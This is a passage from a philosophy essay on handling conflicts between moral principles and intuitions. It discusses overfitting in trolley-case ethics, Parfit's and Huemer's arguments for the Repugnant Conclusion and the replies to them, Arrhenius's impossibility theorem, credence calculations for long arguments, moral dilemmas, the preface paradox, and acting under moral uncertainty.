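The highest rate in the table comes from an experiment Norcross ran in his classes, using a case from Peter Unger. A trolley is heading for six people. One can do nothing, turn it towards three others, send another trolley with two passengers into its path, or stop it with a large man on remote-controlled roller skates. Between 75% and 85% of the students thought it permissible to use the man. When other students heard only the first and last options, between 65% and 75% said that one must do nothing, except in one class, where a slight majority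 thought using the man was permissible. They all agreed that the missing options made no moral difference.

If they were right about that, about 80% of one group and 30% of the other approved of the same act, so the two groups' error rates average at least 45%, whichever answer is correct. Such unreliable judgments can hardly justify any exception, and Kamm's distinctions depend on cases at least as intricate. Judgments about simpler cases may be much more reliable. When Norcross asked his students about the original trolley case first, more than 95% said they would turn the trolley, though the majority was much smaller when he asked about the transplant first.

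The calculation also assumes independent errors, so if the judgments about the footbridge and the transplant share a cause, preserving both adds little more support than preserving one. The 6-bit penalty is uncertain too. People already have the word "means", but "noncausal flip side" needs a definition, and Kamm's readers will disagree about how much that should add to the penalty. Someone who would have accepted any of a thousand distinctions should apply a penalty of about 10 bits to the one they found. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties, because a more complicated theory may explain more. But someone who always prefers the closer fit will add an exception whenever a single judgment doesn't fit.

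### Overfitting

Williamson thinks philosophers often do this. He compares them to a scientist who wants a curve to pass through a set of measurements. An equation with as many adjustable coefficients as there are points can fit them all. But some of the measurements are wrong, so the curve bends to meet the errors and misses the next measurements badly. The scientist can add more coefficients and repeat the mistake. Scientists call this overfitting, and they usually prefer a simpler curve that misses a few points, because the bad measurements then stand out.

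Philosophers' verdicts on imagined cases are like the measurements. Williamson thinks most of them are probably right, but that it would be rash to assume all are. Powers, who extends the charge to ethics, counted 25 trolley cases in the index of a 2022 book by Kamm. If a person's judgments are wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 25 right is about 7%, so a principle that fits all 25 would very probably fit at least one mistake. Assuming an error rate of zero would justify adding any exception that makes a principle fit the judgments, however long the exception is.

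Powers illustrates the danger with Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, yet accepted a husband's authority over his wife. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reasoned, but an exception for wives would fit the principle to a custom that people around Kant took for granted. It would also excuse unequal treatment in work and public life. Someone who refused to add the exception would have noticed that the custom conflicted with the principle.

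Timothy Williamson argues that the philosopher Kit Fine's theory of meaning overfits. In *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, Fine replies that the extra element in his theory is a constant, like the speed of light, and not something he can adjust to suit the data. A defender of double effect could say the same, since whether using people matters morally isn't up to us. Williamson answers in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that people can be ignorant of a constant's value, so a theorist can still try out different values to fit the data. This seems true in ethics too, where nobody can measure the constant.

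Another reply is that a true moral law has no exceptions, so it must give the right answer about tractors and severed heads as well as ordinary cases. Powers accepts this but thinks philosophers can also build moral models, which are useful for predicting what is right without being exactly true. A model should fit the cases that a simple rule can generate, such as harming one to save many, and Powers would not necessarily revise it to fit the tractor case. This is reasonable advice, although Powers admits having no exact way to decide when a rule is too complicated. It also wouldn't have helped with Kant, whose doubtful judgment was about ordinary marriages.

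Michael Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that revising moral views for the sake of simplicity makes most sense if there are moral facts for a simpler theory to get right, and may otherwise be unjustified. The calculation in bits has the same limitation, because judgments can have an error rate only if there is something for them to be wrong about.

Williamson doesn't think the risk of overfitting entitles anyone to ignore an inconvenient judgment. Someone who wants to keep the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, despite the stopped clock, would have to identify the mental shortcut that misleads us, show independently that we use it, and show that it produces the verdict about the clock. They would also have to explain why the word "know" still refers to justified true belief when people use it differently. Someone who drops the judgment against pushing the stranger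 to avoid a complicated principle should likewise be able to explain why so many people get it wrong.

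## Accepting the unwelcome conclusion or rejecting the principle

When no well-supported distinction can reconcile a principle with a conflicting verdict, a person has to give up one of them. Keeping the principle and accepting its unwelcome conclusion is called biting the bullet. Population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, illustrates the drawbacks of each choice well because philosophers have tried nearly every way to avoid one unwelcome conclusion.

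### From mere addition to the Repugnant Conclusion

In 1984 Derek Parfit published an argument for a claim he could not accept. It says that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument, which the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) also sets out, goes as follows:

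1. Start with A, a large population whose members all have excellent lives. Add people whose lives are worth living but much less good, and change nothing for the people already there. Nobody is worse off, so the result, A+, seems no worse than A. This is mere addition.
2. Compare A+ with B, which has the same number of people, all at one level slightly above the average in A+. B has a higher average, a higher total and more equality, so it seems better than A+.
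3. If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B is better than A, although its members are less well off.
4. Repeat these steps from B to C, from C to D and so on, until Z is enormous and its members' lives are barely worth living.

The third step assumes that "better than" is transitive and that, of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. Parfit suggested that A+ might be neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good. In that case it doesn't follow that B is better than A, so the argument fails at the first comparison in the chain.

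Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) blocks this reply by making the original people slightly better off when the others arrive. His version also needs only two comparisons. On his scale, a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding scores 0.

| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
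| Z | The 100 million people of A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The argument has three premises:

- **Benign addition:** making everyone in a world better off while adding people with worthwhile lives makes the world better. So A+ is better than A.
- **Non-anti-egalitarianism:** of two worlds with the same people, one is better if it has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution. So Z is better than A+.
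- **Transitivity:** so Z is better than A.

Everyone who would exist in either world has a selfish reason to prefer A+ to A, since the first million gain a point and the others would rather live at level 1 than not at all. The second premise could fail only if equality made things worse, which hardly anyone believes. These premises and the belief that A is better than Z form a conflict set with four minimal repairs. Like the pond argument, this one also has an unstated premise, that one outcome can be better than another overall. Judith Jarvis Thomson denied this, holding that things are good only for someone, for some purpose or in some other particular way.

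### What each way out costs

Benign addition is false on critical-level views, where a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold higher than 0. John Broome argues that lives below the threshold make the world worse. Suppose the threshold is 10, so that each life contributes its welfare minus 10. A is then worth 90 million, A+ is worth −800 million and Z is worth −700 million, which makes A the best of the three. But a million people in torment at −100 are worth −110 million, and sixteen million people at level 3 are worth −112 million. The world of slightly good lives would therefore be worse than the world of torment. Huemer finds this far less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, though Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson accept it.

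Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The Oxford Uehiro Centre, on its ethics blog, describes their defenders as getting "off the bus early", because they care about making existing people happy and not about creating more happy people. This is a natural reply if the only change is that more people exist, but it works less well against Huemer's version, where A+ also benefits the original million and so is better than A even on a person-affecting view. Jan Narveson's theory, for example, ranks A+ above A but still ranks A above Z, which violates transitivity. It also has the ugly consequence that creating ten billion people who would live in constant agony would be an improvement if it made everyone now alive slightly happier. On Narveson's view the ten billion are not worse off, since they would otherwise have had no welfare at all.

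Average utilitarians rank worlds by average welfare and so put A far above Z. But if a million people are at welfare level 100, adding one person at −10 leaves the average at 99.9999, while adding a million people at level 1 cuts it to 50.5. Average utilitarians therefore have to prefer adding the miserable person. On variable-value views, each new life counts for less as the population grows, so whether a couple has reason to have a child could depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how happy they were. Parfit came to prefer perfectionism, on which losing one of the best things in life is a change for the worse however much people gain in other ways. This could make it more important for a few people to hear Mozart than for millions to have food and shelter, and Parfit admitted that the view sometimes struck him as crazy.

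Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels give up transitivity, which lets them accept both comparisons and still hold that A is better than Z. A standard objection is that circular preferences can cost a person money. Someone who ranked three paintings in a circle would pay a little to exchange the first for the second, the second for the third and the third for the first, and end up with the original painting and less money. Huemer's objection doesn't involve trading. Suppose four unrelated things are ranked in a circle, with W better than X, X than Y, Y than Z and Z than W. Then W and Y together should be better than X and Z, because W is better than X and Y is better than Z. But X and Z together should also be better than W and Y, because X is better than Y and Z is better than W. Temkin himself thought that without transitivity there might be no rational basis for choosing between almost any alternatives.

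### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no ranking of populations can meet five conditions that most people would accept, so any new theory will also have to violate at least one of them. Because some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, he didn't require a ranking to avoid it. He used a weaker condition, only slightly stronger than avoiding what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On that conclusion, a population of people in torment and enough people with lives barely worth living can be better than a population of excellent lives, however many people are in torment. On Huemer's scale, a million people at −100 and 201 million people at 1 have a total welfare of 101 million, while a million people at 100 have only 100 million. Huemer thinks the world with more total welfare is better as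 far as welfare goes, so he has to accept this conclusion too.

Put roughly, the five conditions are:

- Of two populations of the same size, one is better if its members are all equally well off and better off than anyone in the other.
- Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones makes up for a slight loss to one person.
- Raising one person slightly is no improvement if enough others have to drop to a lower level.
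- There is some number of bad lives such that adding them is no better than adding any number of good lives.
- Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of dreadful lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

The theorem assumes transitivity, but Arrhenius argues that dropping it doesn't remove the difficulty. He can restate the result in terms of what a person ought to choose, and then in some situations every available act is wrong. He concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false, though the proof doesn't identify which one.

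Knutsson thinks that making happy people happier can never make up for someone else's suffering, so he rejects conditions like the second and regards the theorems as no threat to his view. Another reply is to deny the proof's assumption that a finite series of slight changes can lead from any level of welfare to any other. This makes it possible to meet all five conditions, but it is hard to believe, since adding pain one second at a time could presumably turn the best life into a terrible one.

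### Reasons to bite the bullet

Torbjörn Tännsjö has defended the Repugnant Conclusion for decades. He suggests comparing a small chance of living in A, and a large chance of ceasing to exist, with the certainty of living in Z. On Huemer's numbers, there is one place in A for every hundred in Z, so the gamble gives a 1% chance of a life at welfare level 100, an average of 1, while Z gives a certain 3. Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg also think that privileged people in rich countries typically have lives barely worth living, in which case Z would be much less grim than it sounds. Huemer remarks that people differ widely in how plausible they find this claim.

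Huemer defends the conclusion by trying to explain away the intuition that A is better than Z. People may be asking which world they would rather live in, and that question leaves out how many others get to live. They can't picture the difference between a million and a billion. They also underrate how small amounts add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, it's hard to tell a life at welfare level 2 from one at −1, so people may be imagining Z as a world of bad lives.

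Mogensen (2022) considers the evidence that we can't trust our intuitions about large numbers, including studies showing that people respond less and less to each additional death, and finds it unconvincing. One can also test the explanation with smaller numbers. If only total welfare matters, two hundred people at level 1 are better than one person at 100. Anyone who still prefers the one person can't attribute that preference to a failure to imagine billions, although the other three biases might still affect it. And explaining the intuition away would only remove it as evidence against Z, so the case for Z would still depend on the premises.

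Huemer also has arguments that don't rely on benign addition. In one, Jon and Mary are considering a third child, who would have a good life but leave them slightly worse off. A friend says it would be better not to have the child. They have Sally anyway. Twenty years later, everything has gone as expected, and the friend says at dinner that it would have been better if Sally had never been born. Most people find the first remark reasonable and the second outrageous, but if one is true, so is the other. Huemer trusts the reaction to the second remark and concludes that a new life can make up for a loss to people who already exist. But the second remark may be outrageous only because Sally is sitting there, which wouldn't show that it is false.

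Huemer notes that whole societies have found slavery or human sacrifice acceptable, which is also a more general reason to distrust the intuition. But benign addition and the other premises rest on what seems obvious to us too, so this is a reason to be less confident in all four conflicting claims.

### Dropping the requirement

Many philosophers long treated avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a condition that any acceptable theory had to meet. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), whose twenty-nine authors include Tännsjö and Broome, argues that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the conclusion. The authors don't claim that the conclusion is true, or even that avoiding it isn't desirable, and their reasons differ. Some distrust the intuition, some doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning, and some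 think that populations of the required size could never exist, so nothing repugnant would follow in practice. They quote Parfit, who late in his career called his earlier reasoning a mistake: "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson define the Repugnant Conclusion more broadly and prove that any plausible ranking implies some instance of it, which would make it useless for choosing between theories. Even average utilitarianism implies one. Suppose a billion people have already lived neutral lives at level 0. Adding a million people at 100 raises the average to 0.10, while adding 200 million people at 1 raises it to 0.17, so an average utilitarian prefers the 200 million. A critic could answer that this instance depends on a particular past, whereas a total utilitarian has to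 accept the original conclusion whatever the past was like. That seems a fair reason to keep counting the original conclusion against a theory, as long as it is one objection among others.

### How confidence leaks out of a long argument

Parfit's late remark is too strong if it means that an implausible conclusion never counts against an argument. Moore rejected Russell's argument because he was surer that his pencil existed than that the argument was sound. Huemer gives the similar example of Zeno's argument that nothing moves, which people were right to reject long before anyone could find the flaw.

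Suppose someone's credences are 0.9 in benign addition, 0.95 in non-anti-egalitarianism, 0.98 in transitivity and 0.95 in A's being better than Z. If the errors are independent, learning that the four claims can't all be true lowers these credences to 0.51, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.75, so this person should give up benign addition. If they had started with a credence of only 0.8 in A's being better than Z, it would have fallen to 0.39, and they should have accepted the unwelcome conclusion instead.

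Long arguments are also weak because small doubts about each step can add up. If a person gives each of 100 independent steps a credence of 0.99, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. They should be at least this confident in the conclusion, since it might be true even if a step is wrong, but the argument gives them no reason to be more confident. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, the chance is 0.99. If the person is sure that exactly one step is wrong and thinks each is equally likely to be the one, they should still give every step a credence of 0.99, but the chance that all of them are right is zero, so they should give the argument no weight.

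| Steps, each at 0.99 | All stand or fall together | Independent | At most one can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Most real arguments fall in between. If about nine-tenths of each step's risk of error comes from a single shared source, the chance that all 100 steps are right is about 0.90.

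Parfit's argument, going letter by letter from A to Z, has 25 rounds of two comparisons each. Every round uses the same two principles, so if mere addition is right in the first round, it is very likely right in the twentieth. It would therefore be wrong to treat the comparisons as fifty independent steps, which would give the argument about a 0.61 chance of being right if each step had a 0.99 chance. A perfectionist would disagree, because they think that at some point in the series people lose something, such as Mozart's music, that no number of lesser lives can replace. For them the last column is closer to the truth, even though each step looks harmless.

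If each of the three premises in Huemer's version has a 0.99 chance of being right, the chance that all are right is at least 0.97, however the errors are related. His critics therefore can't object that the argument is too long, and have to say which premise they trust much less than that. A conclusion also gains support when several long arguments reach it independently. Three independent arguments, each with a 0.37 chance of being sound, give a 0.75 chance that at least one is sound. Huemer offers three more arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, including the one about Sally, but all three depend on the idea that creating a happy person makes the world better. Someone with a person-affecting view can reject them together, so they add less support than three independent arguments would.

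### Principled and convenient stopping points

Almost everyone who follows moral arguments at some point refuses to accept where one leads, and the refusal may be reasonable. Huemer lists five reasons to give up an intuition: it conflicts with firm and widely shared beliefs, a known bias could explain it, several independent arguments count against it, other intuitions and theory give it little support, and the opposite view has a simple explanation. He thinks that all five apply to the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion, and that only a dogmatist would keep such an intuition. When only the first applies, he says, reasonable people can disagree.

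The judgment that a doctor may not kill a healthy patient for his organs does much better on this list, because it fits other judgments about using people and the doctrine of double effect at least partly explains it. Someone who rejects a principle because it conflicts with this judgment therefore has more support than their dislike of the conclusion. The belief that the well-off may ignore famine does worse, since self-interest so easily explains why people hold it.

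Someone who refuses on principle to follow an argument to its conclusion should be able to say which premise they reject and accept what follows from rejecting it. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson do this when they accept that enough slightly good lives would be worse than a world of torment. It would be unprincipled to escape the Repugnant Conclusion by saying that creating happy people has no value, and then argue that human extinction would be terrible because of all the happy people who would never exist.

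People who can't say which premise is wrong are in a harder position. They can't check that A is better than Z the way Zeno's critics could see that things move. But the size of their revision can still show that it is unjustified. In the example above, the conflict reduced the person's credence in transitivity from 0.98 to 0.90. Someone who had never doubted transitivity before encountering Parfit's argument, and then drops their credence to 0.5, needs a reason other than wanting to keep ranking A above Z.

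## Leaving the conflict unresolved

Someone who accepts all three of Huemer's premises and still ranks A above Z may find no good reason to reject any of the four claims. They can reject one anyway or leave the conflict unresolved. Whether leaving it unresolved is reasonable depends partly on the kind of conflict. In a dilemma, two sound duties clash in a particular case, so there is no mistake to correct, but in a contradiction, at least one commitment is false and the person doesn't know which.

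### Dilemmas

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to fight the Germans, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. He believed he had a duty to fight and a duty to stay with her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces a genuine dilemma if they must do each of two things, can do either, cannot do both, and neither duty overrides the other. In an example from Plato, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. This isn't a genuine dilemma, because preventing harm plainly matters more than returning the weapon on time.

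"The student ought to stay" and "the student ought to go" don't contradict each other, even if he can't do both. Ruth Marcus proposed in 1980 that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. A defence lawyer must keep a client's confidences and must also be candid with the court, and these duties conflict when a client commits perjury. In a world where clients never lied under oath, lawyers could always honour both. A lawyer who decided after one such case that confidences don't matter would give up a sound commitment even though the two duties were already consistent.

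In the pond conflict, by contrast, someone who wades in and also donates to famine relief has done nothing that (a), (b) or (c) forbids. But if the four unstated premises are true, the three claims still can't all be true.

In his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*, Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. Seeing that two beliefs can't both be true weakens at least one of them, but when two desires conflict, the one a person doesn't act on usually survives and may return as regret. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire. Fives (2024) objects that it takes a further argument to show why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Even if the student owes his mother an apology for leaving, that wouldn't show that he did wrong. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) argues that someone who did the right thing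 may owe an apology without having faced a genuine dilemma.

Value pluralists expect dilemmas. Isaiah Berlin, for example, held that liberty, equality and other goods are distinct, that they sometimes conflict, and that no single measure ranks them in every case. But anyone who believes in dilemmas has to give up something else. Most people accept that "ought implies can", meaning that a person only has a duty to do what they can do. Most also accept "agglomeration", the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Together these imply that it both is and isn't true that the student ought to do the two things he can't combine. Williams gave up agglomeration, E. J. Lemmon gave up "ought implies can", and others deny that there are any genuine dilemmas. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of moral conflict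 but thinks rejecting every use of agglomeration was too crude. Someone who ought to feed the cat and ought to post a letter surely ought to do both.

Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist say that the duty is often to do one thing or the other. A rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers does nothing wrong, whichever they save. This is harder to accept for Sophie, in William Styron's novel, who is forced at a concentration camp to choose which of her two children will die. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, suggests deliberating on the working assumption that there are no dilemmas. This seems good advice whether or not dilemmas exist, because a person who declares one too early stops looking for a way to honour both duties.

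People who leave a conflict unresolved may stop asking whether both duties are real. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to return Jim, who has escaped from slavery, to his owner, but he can't bring himself to betray a friend. The two rules pass Marcus's test for consistency because people could obey both in a world without runaways. If Huck regarded his situation as a tragic dilemma, he would go on believing in a duty he never had.

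### Contradictions with an unknown culprit

When commitments really can't all be true, the case for waiting comes mainly from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) distinguished proof, which shows what follows from premises, from reasoning, which changes one's beliefs and may mean abandoning a premise. "Avoid inconsistency" is therefore a good rule with exceptions. A person who finds a contradiction may see no easy way to remove it and may lack the time or ability to work out the best way. Harman thought that they should then, at least sometimes, "acquiesce in the contradiction while trying to keep it fairly isolated", and he took this to be the right attitude for most people towards many paradoxes. His deeper reason was that people shouldn't change their view without a positive reason, and should change it as little as they can. Removing every inconsistency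 would sometimes mean abandoning too much.

Harman added in 2011 that checking all one's beliefs for consistency is computationally intractable, so it isn't normally rational to spend much effort on it. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, warned against inferring that one method of revising beliefs is rational because its rival is too hard. Difficulty is a poor excuse for waiting in the pond case, because the person has already found the conflict and can list seven repairs in a few minutes. If they have an excuse, it is that none of the repairs looks right.

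Pinto, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, argued that inconsistency is a fault mainly because it involves at least one false belief, and that the fault need not be serious. If a person is sure of the unstated premises and starts with a credence of 0.9 in each of (a), (b) and (c), discovering the conflict lowers each to 0.63. Each commitment is still more likely to be true than false, so dropping any one of them would probably mean giving up a truth. If they think a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, they should keep all three. If they think it is twice as bad, a belief is worth having only when its credence is above two-thirds, and they should suspend judgment on all three, as Huemer's sceptic does.

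This argument gets stronger as the conflict set gets larger. At least one member of the set is false, so the credences in *n* members can add up to at most *n* − 1. If two commitments contradict each other directly, they can't both have a credence above one half, so keeping both is hard to defend. Three commitments in conflict can each have a credence of up to 0.67, and the seven items in the full version of the pond argument can each have up to 0.86.

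### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives the best-known example of a large conflict set. An author believes every statement in their new book, but readers found mistakes in all their earlier books, so they say in the preface that this one must contain some too. The statements in the book and preface can't all be true, but the author seems entirely reasonable. If the book makes 300 claims, each with an independent 0.99 chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 0.05.

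Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set isn't, so the author would have to change something to have a rational position. Littlejohn (2024) defends the inconsistency by arguing that it would be dogmatic to deny that the book contains a mistake, arbitrary to stop believing only some of its claims, and far too sceptical to believe none of them.

David Christensen took the argument further in *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004). Talbott's (2005) review retells the book's example of a historian, X, who thinks that two of his colleagues check details more carefully than he does and expects reviewers to find errors even in their new books. If X's beliefs had to be consistent and include everything that follows from them, he would have to believe that his own new book has no errors. Christensen then imagines a society that offers a large cash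 prize for any history book in which nobody finds an error within a year. Under the same requirement, X would have to expect to win the prize, and it would be silly for him to accept a good deal on a used car now, when he could soon afford the car of his dreams.

Christensen concluded that logic constrains degrees of confidence, which should follow the laws of probability, but doesn't require all-or-nothing beliefs to be consistent. Those laws allow X to be 99% confident of each claim and 95% confident that at least one is wrong. They also allow a person to have a credence of 0.63 in each of (a), (b) and (c) while knowing that the three can't all be true, and so having zero credence that they all are.

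Talbott objects that the same argument counts against Christensen's own standard. People also make mistakes about probability, so nobody should believe that their degrees of confidence are perfectly coherent. Christensen's ideal thinker would also need to know every logical truth and could give the trillionth digit of pi without looking it up. This is a good objection to treating perfect coherence as a standard people could meet, but it gives no reason to return to demanding consistent beliefs, which are also too hard to guarantee.

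Leaving the conflict unresolved is also easier to justify in the preface case than in the pond case. The author has no reason to suspect one sentence more than another, but well-off people have a reason to suspect (b), because it favours them. Someone who says "everybody has some false beliefs" to avoid thinking about (b) is misusing the paradox.

### Whether a contradiction spreads

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a person believes that refusing to donate is not seriously wrong, but also believes, because of (a) and (c), that it is. The first belief implies that either refusing is not seriously wrong or they may cheat their business partner. The second belief rules out the first alternative, so they may cheat their business partner. They could prove in the same way that they may not.

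Nobody reasons like this, and Harman's distinction explains why they don't have to, since a person can doubt a premise instead. Hofweber similarly argues in *The unrevisability of logic* that, when faced with a paradox, even someone whose logic lets them derive any conclusion can rationally refuse to accept those conclusions. Degrees of confidence give another explanation. The argument about the business partner needs two premises that can't both be true, so their joint probability is zero and they give the conclusion no support.

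A person should avoid relying on every member of a conflict set in one argument. They should also notice when they use different members on different occasions, citing (b) when a charity writes to them and (c) when they criticise a neighbour who ignores the homeless. They can still use any conclusion that holds whichever commitment is false. If they give up (a) or (b), leaving the child to drown and refusing to donate are equally wrong, and if they give up (c), leaving the child to drown is worse. In each case, leaving the child to drown is at least as wrong as refusing to donate.

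### Whether someone can exploit the conflict

Inconsistent confidence can cost a person money, just as circular preferences can. Suppose a bookmaker who can settle moral questions sells tickets that pay $1 if a commitment is true. Someone who is 90% confident in each of (a), (b) and (c) thinks 90 cents is a fair price for each ticket and pays $2.70 for all three. At most two can pay out, so the person is certain to lose at least 70 cents. Christensen argues that the bets reveal a defect in the person's confidence even though no such bookmaker exists.

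Lowering the credences to reflect the conflict removes the certain loss without requiring a choice between the commitments. At 0.63 each, the tickets cost $1.89 and may return $2. Lower credences don't protect someone whose behaviour keeps changing. A donor who sets up a monthly gift after reading Singer, cancels it before a holiday and restarts it in the autumn may pay a fee each time and end up where they began. They can avoid this without deciding whether Singer is right if they choose a policy, keep to it until they learn something new, and refuse any exchange that would only return them to an earlier position at a cost.

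### Choosing an act while the question is open

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose a way to choose such a policy in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They recommend treating uncertainty about morality much as people treat uncertainty about facts. For each available act, a person estimates how good it would be if a given moral view were true, multiplies that by their credence in the view, and adds up the results across all the views they are considering. The total is the act's expected moral value, which the book calls expected choiceworthiness.

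Suppose a woman has $10,000 that she promised to spend on her daughter's tuition, and she reads Singer. She is sure of (a), but has a credence of 0.6 that (b) is mistaken and 0.4 that (c) is. If (b) is mistaken, children abroad have as strong a claim on her as the child in the pond, and giving away all the money is best, although the first $5,000 does most of the good because the best programme can't use much more. If (c) is mistaken, she has only a weak reason to help people she can't see. Giving away half would then wrong her daughter slightly, since her daughter could borrow the rest, and giving away everything would wrong her much more.

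| Act | Value if (b) is mistaken | Value if (c) is mistaken | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give half | 80 | −10 | 44 |
| Give all | 100 | −60 | 36 |

If she had to revise her commitments first, she would give up (b), the one more likely to be wrong, and then give away all the money. If she gave up (c), she would keep the money. Giving half is better, although it isn't the top choice on either view. It remains the best choice as long as her credence that (b) is mistaken is between about 0.11 and 0.71, so she doesn't need to know that credence precisely.

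The result depends on putting both moral views on one scale. If a wrong to her daughter counted half as much as in the table, giving half would have an expected value of 46 and giving all would have 48. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss ways to set a common scale, including adjusting each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance. It isn't obvious why that should match what matters morally. Expected value calculations also have trouble with views that claim enormous stakes, because such a view can determine the result even when it has a tiny credence. The calculation still helps the woman see which of her estimates would change the answer if revised.

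She should also count the value of being able to change her mind. If she could find out for certain which commitment was mistaken before spending anything, she would give all the money in one case and keep it in the other, for an expected value of 60. Waiting could therefore be worth up to 16 more than giving half now. But she probably won't find out for certain. Even if she did, the expected value of waiting would be only 42 if a year's delay reduced the value of giving everything from 100 to 70. "Prefer the reversible act" is good advice, but it doesn't automatically favour keeping the money, because a child's death during the delay is as irreversible as a donation.

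People who disagree can also act without settling the theory. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. People may want to protect an endangered species because they think humans owe something to nature, that its ecosystem needs it, or that it might yield a medicine. They can support the same law without deciding which reason is right. Sunstein was mainly interested in judges, who have to decide cases together and have little time for philosophy. One person can use the same approach by looking for an act that every plausible repair supports, such as saving a child when that takes almost no sacrifice. The agreement doesn't show that the act is right, though. Well-off people with very different moral theories might all agree that a small donation is enough because they all want to keep their money.

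### Questions that may have no settled answer

All of this assumes that more thought or evidence could in principle show which commitment is mistaken. In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, Richard Ngo doubts this is always possible. He thinks no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to all moral dilemmas while also being as simple, precise and free of arbitrary choices as we want. We may therefore have to accept a theory that sometimes gives no verdict, is vague and can't be made precise, or changes its principles at an arbitrary point, such as when more than a certain number of lives are at stake.

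His main reason is evolutionary. Moral intuitions helped our ancestors coordinate by producing reactions to familiar events, and the pressures that shaped them sometimes conflicted. We shouldn't expect principles built from these reactions to give useful or even consistent answers about situations on a vastly larger scale. One of his examples is that most people think killing children is terrible and choosing not to have them is fine, yet also think human extinction would be terrible even if it happened because nobody had children. The Repugnant Conclusion is another. He also argues that many moral concepts have no exact boundaries, just as nothing settles whether a flat rock on stilts is a table. He thinks appealing to what we would believe after ideal reflection doesn't help, because there are many ways to idealise a person and they could lead to very different ethical beliefs.

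The evolutionary argument explains why our intuitions conflict, but conflicting intuitions don't show that there is no right answer. People's intuitions about motion also conflict, yet there are right answers about motion. Ngo acknowledges that his view is easier to accept for people who think moral claims are more like tastes than facts, since nobody expects a simple theory of exactly which foods a person enjoys. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Arguments for moral indefinability* prefers to give up the idea that there is only one ethics.

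If Ngo is right about a particular question, there is no fact that would make the woman's credence of 0.6 right or wrong. She could still read the figures as a measure of how much each consideration matters to her, and giving half would be a reasonable compromise, but no later discovery could show that it was correct. His argument seems stronger for populations of many billions than for the pond and the famine, where the choice involves a few thousand dollars and children in ordinary danger. Ngo still takes demanding arguments seriously, even if some moral questions are indefinable. He thinks almost everyone should pay much more attention to utilitarian ideas, because rejecting them would mean giving up even more important intuitions.

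### What waiting costs

Someone who hasn't decided between (b) and (c) still does something with their money each month, and if they carry on as before, they are acting on (b). Waiting often harms someone other than the person who waits. If a slaveholder found the arguments for and against slavery evenly balanced, and changed nothing until he could settle the question, the people he enslaved would have borne all the harm of his delay. Anyone leaving a conflict open should therefore ask who would be harmed if they are wrong, and whether they could do something in the meantime to reduce that risk.

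Following Harman's advice to isolate the contradiction can also keep a mistake from being found. Comparing the conflict among (a), (b) and (c) with the one among (b), (e) and (f) suggests that (b) is the problem. A person who isolates each conflict, and thinks about each only when it comes up, will never make that comparison. They may see two unrelated puzzles, each with several possible solutions, and keep the one belief that causes both. Because they avoid using that commitment in arguments, they also stop drawing conclusions from it that someone could check.

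It helps to write down the conflict, the suspected commitments, how confident the person is in each, and what evidence would change that confidence. The person can then compare new conflicts with old ones, and they have a reason other than guilt to return to the question. The record also makes it easier to reopen a revision, including one they made with AI help. Setting a date for the next review helps too, because people who benefit from a belief are unlikely to feel that it is time to reconsider it.

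## Whether the demand for coherence favours theory over intuition

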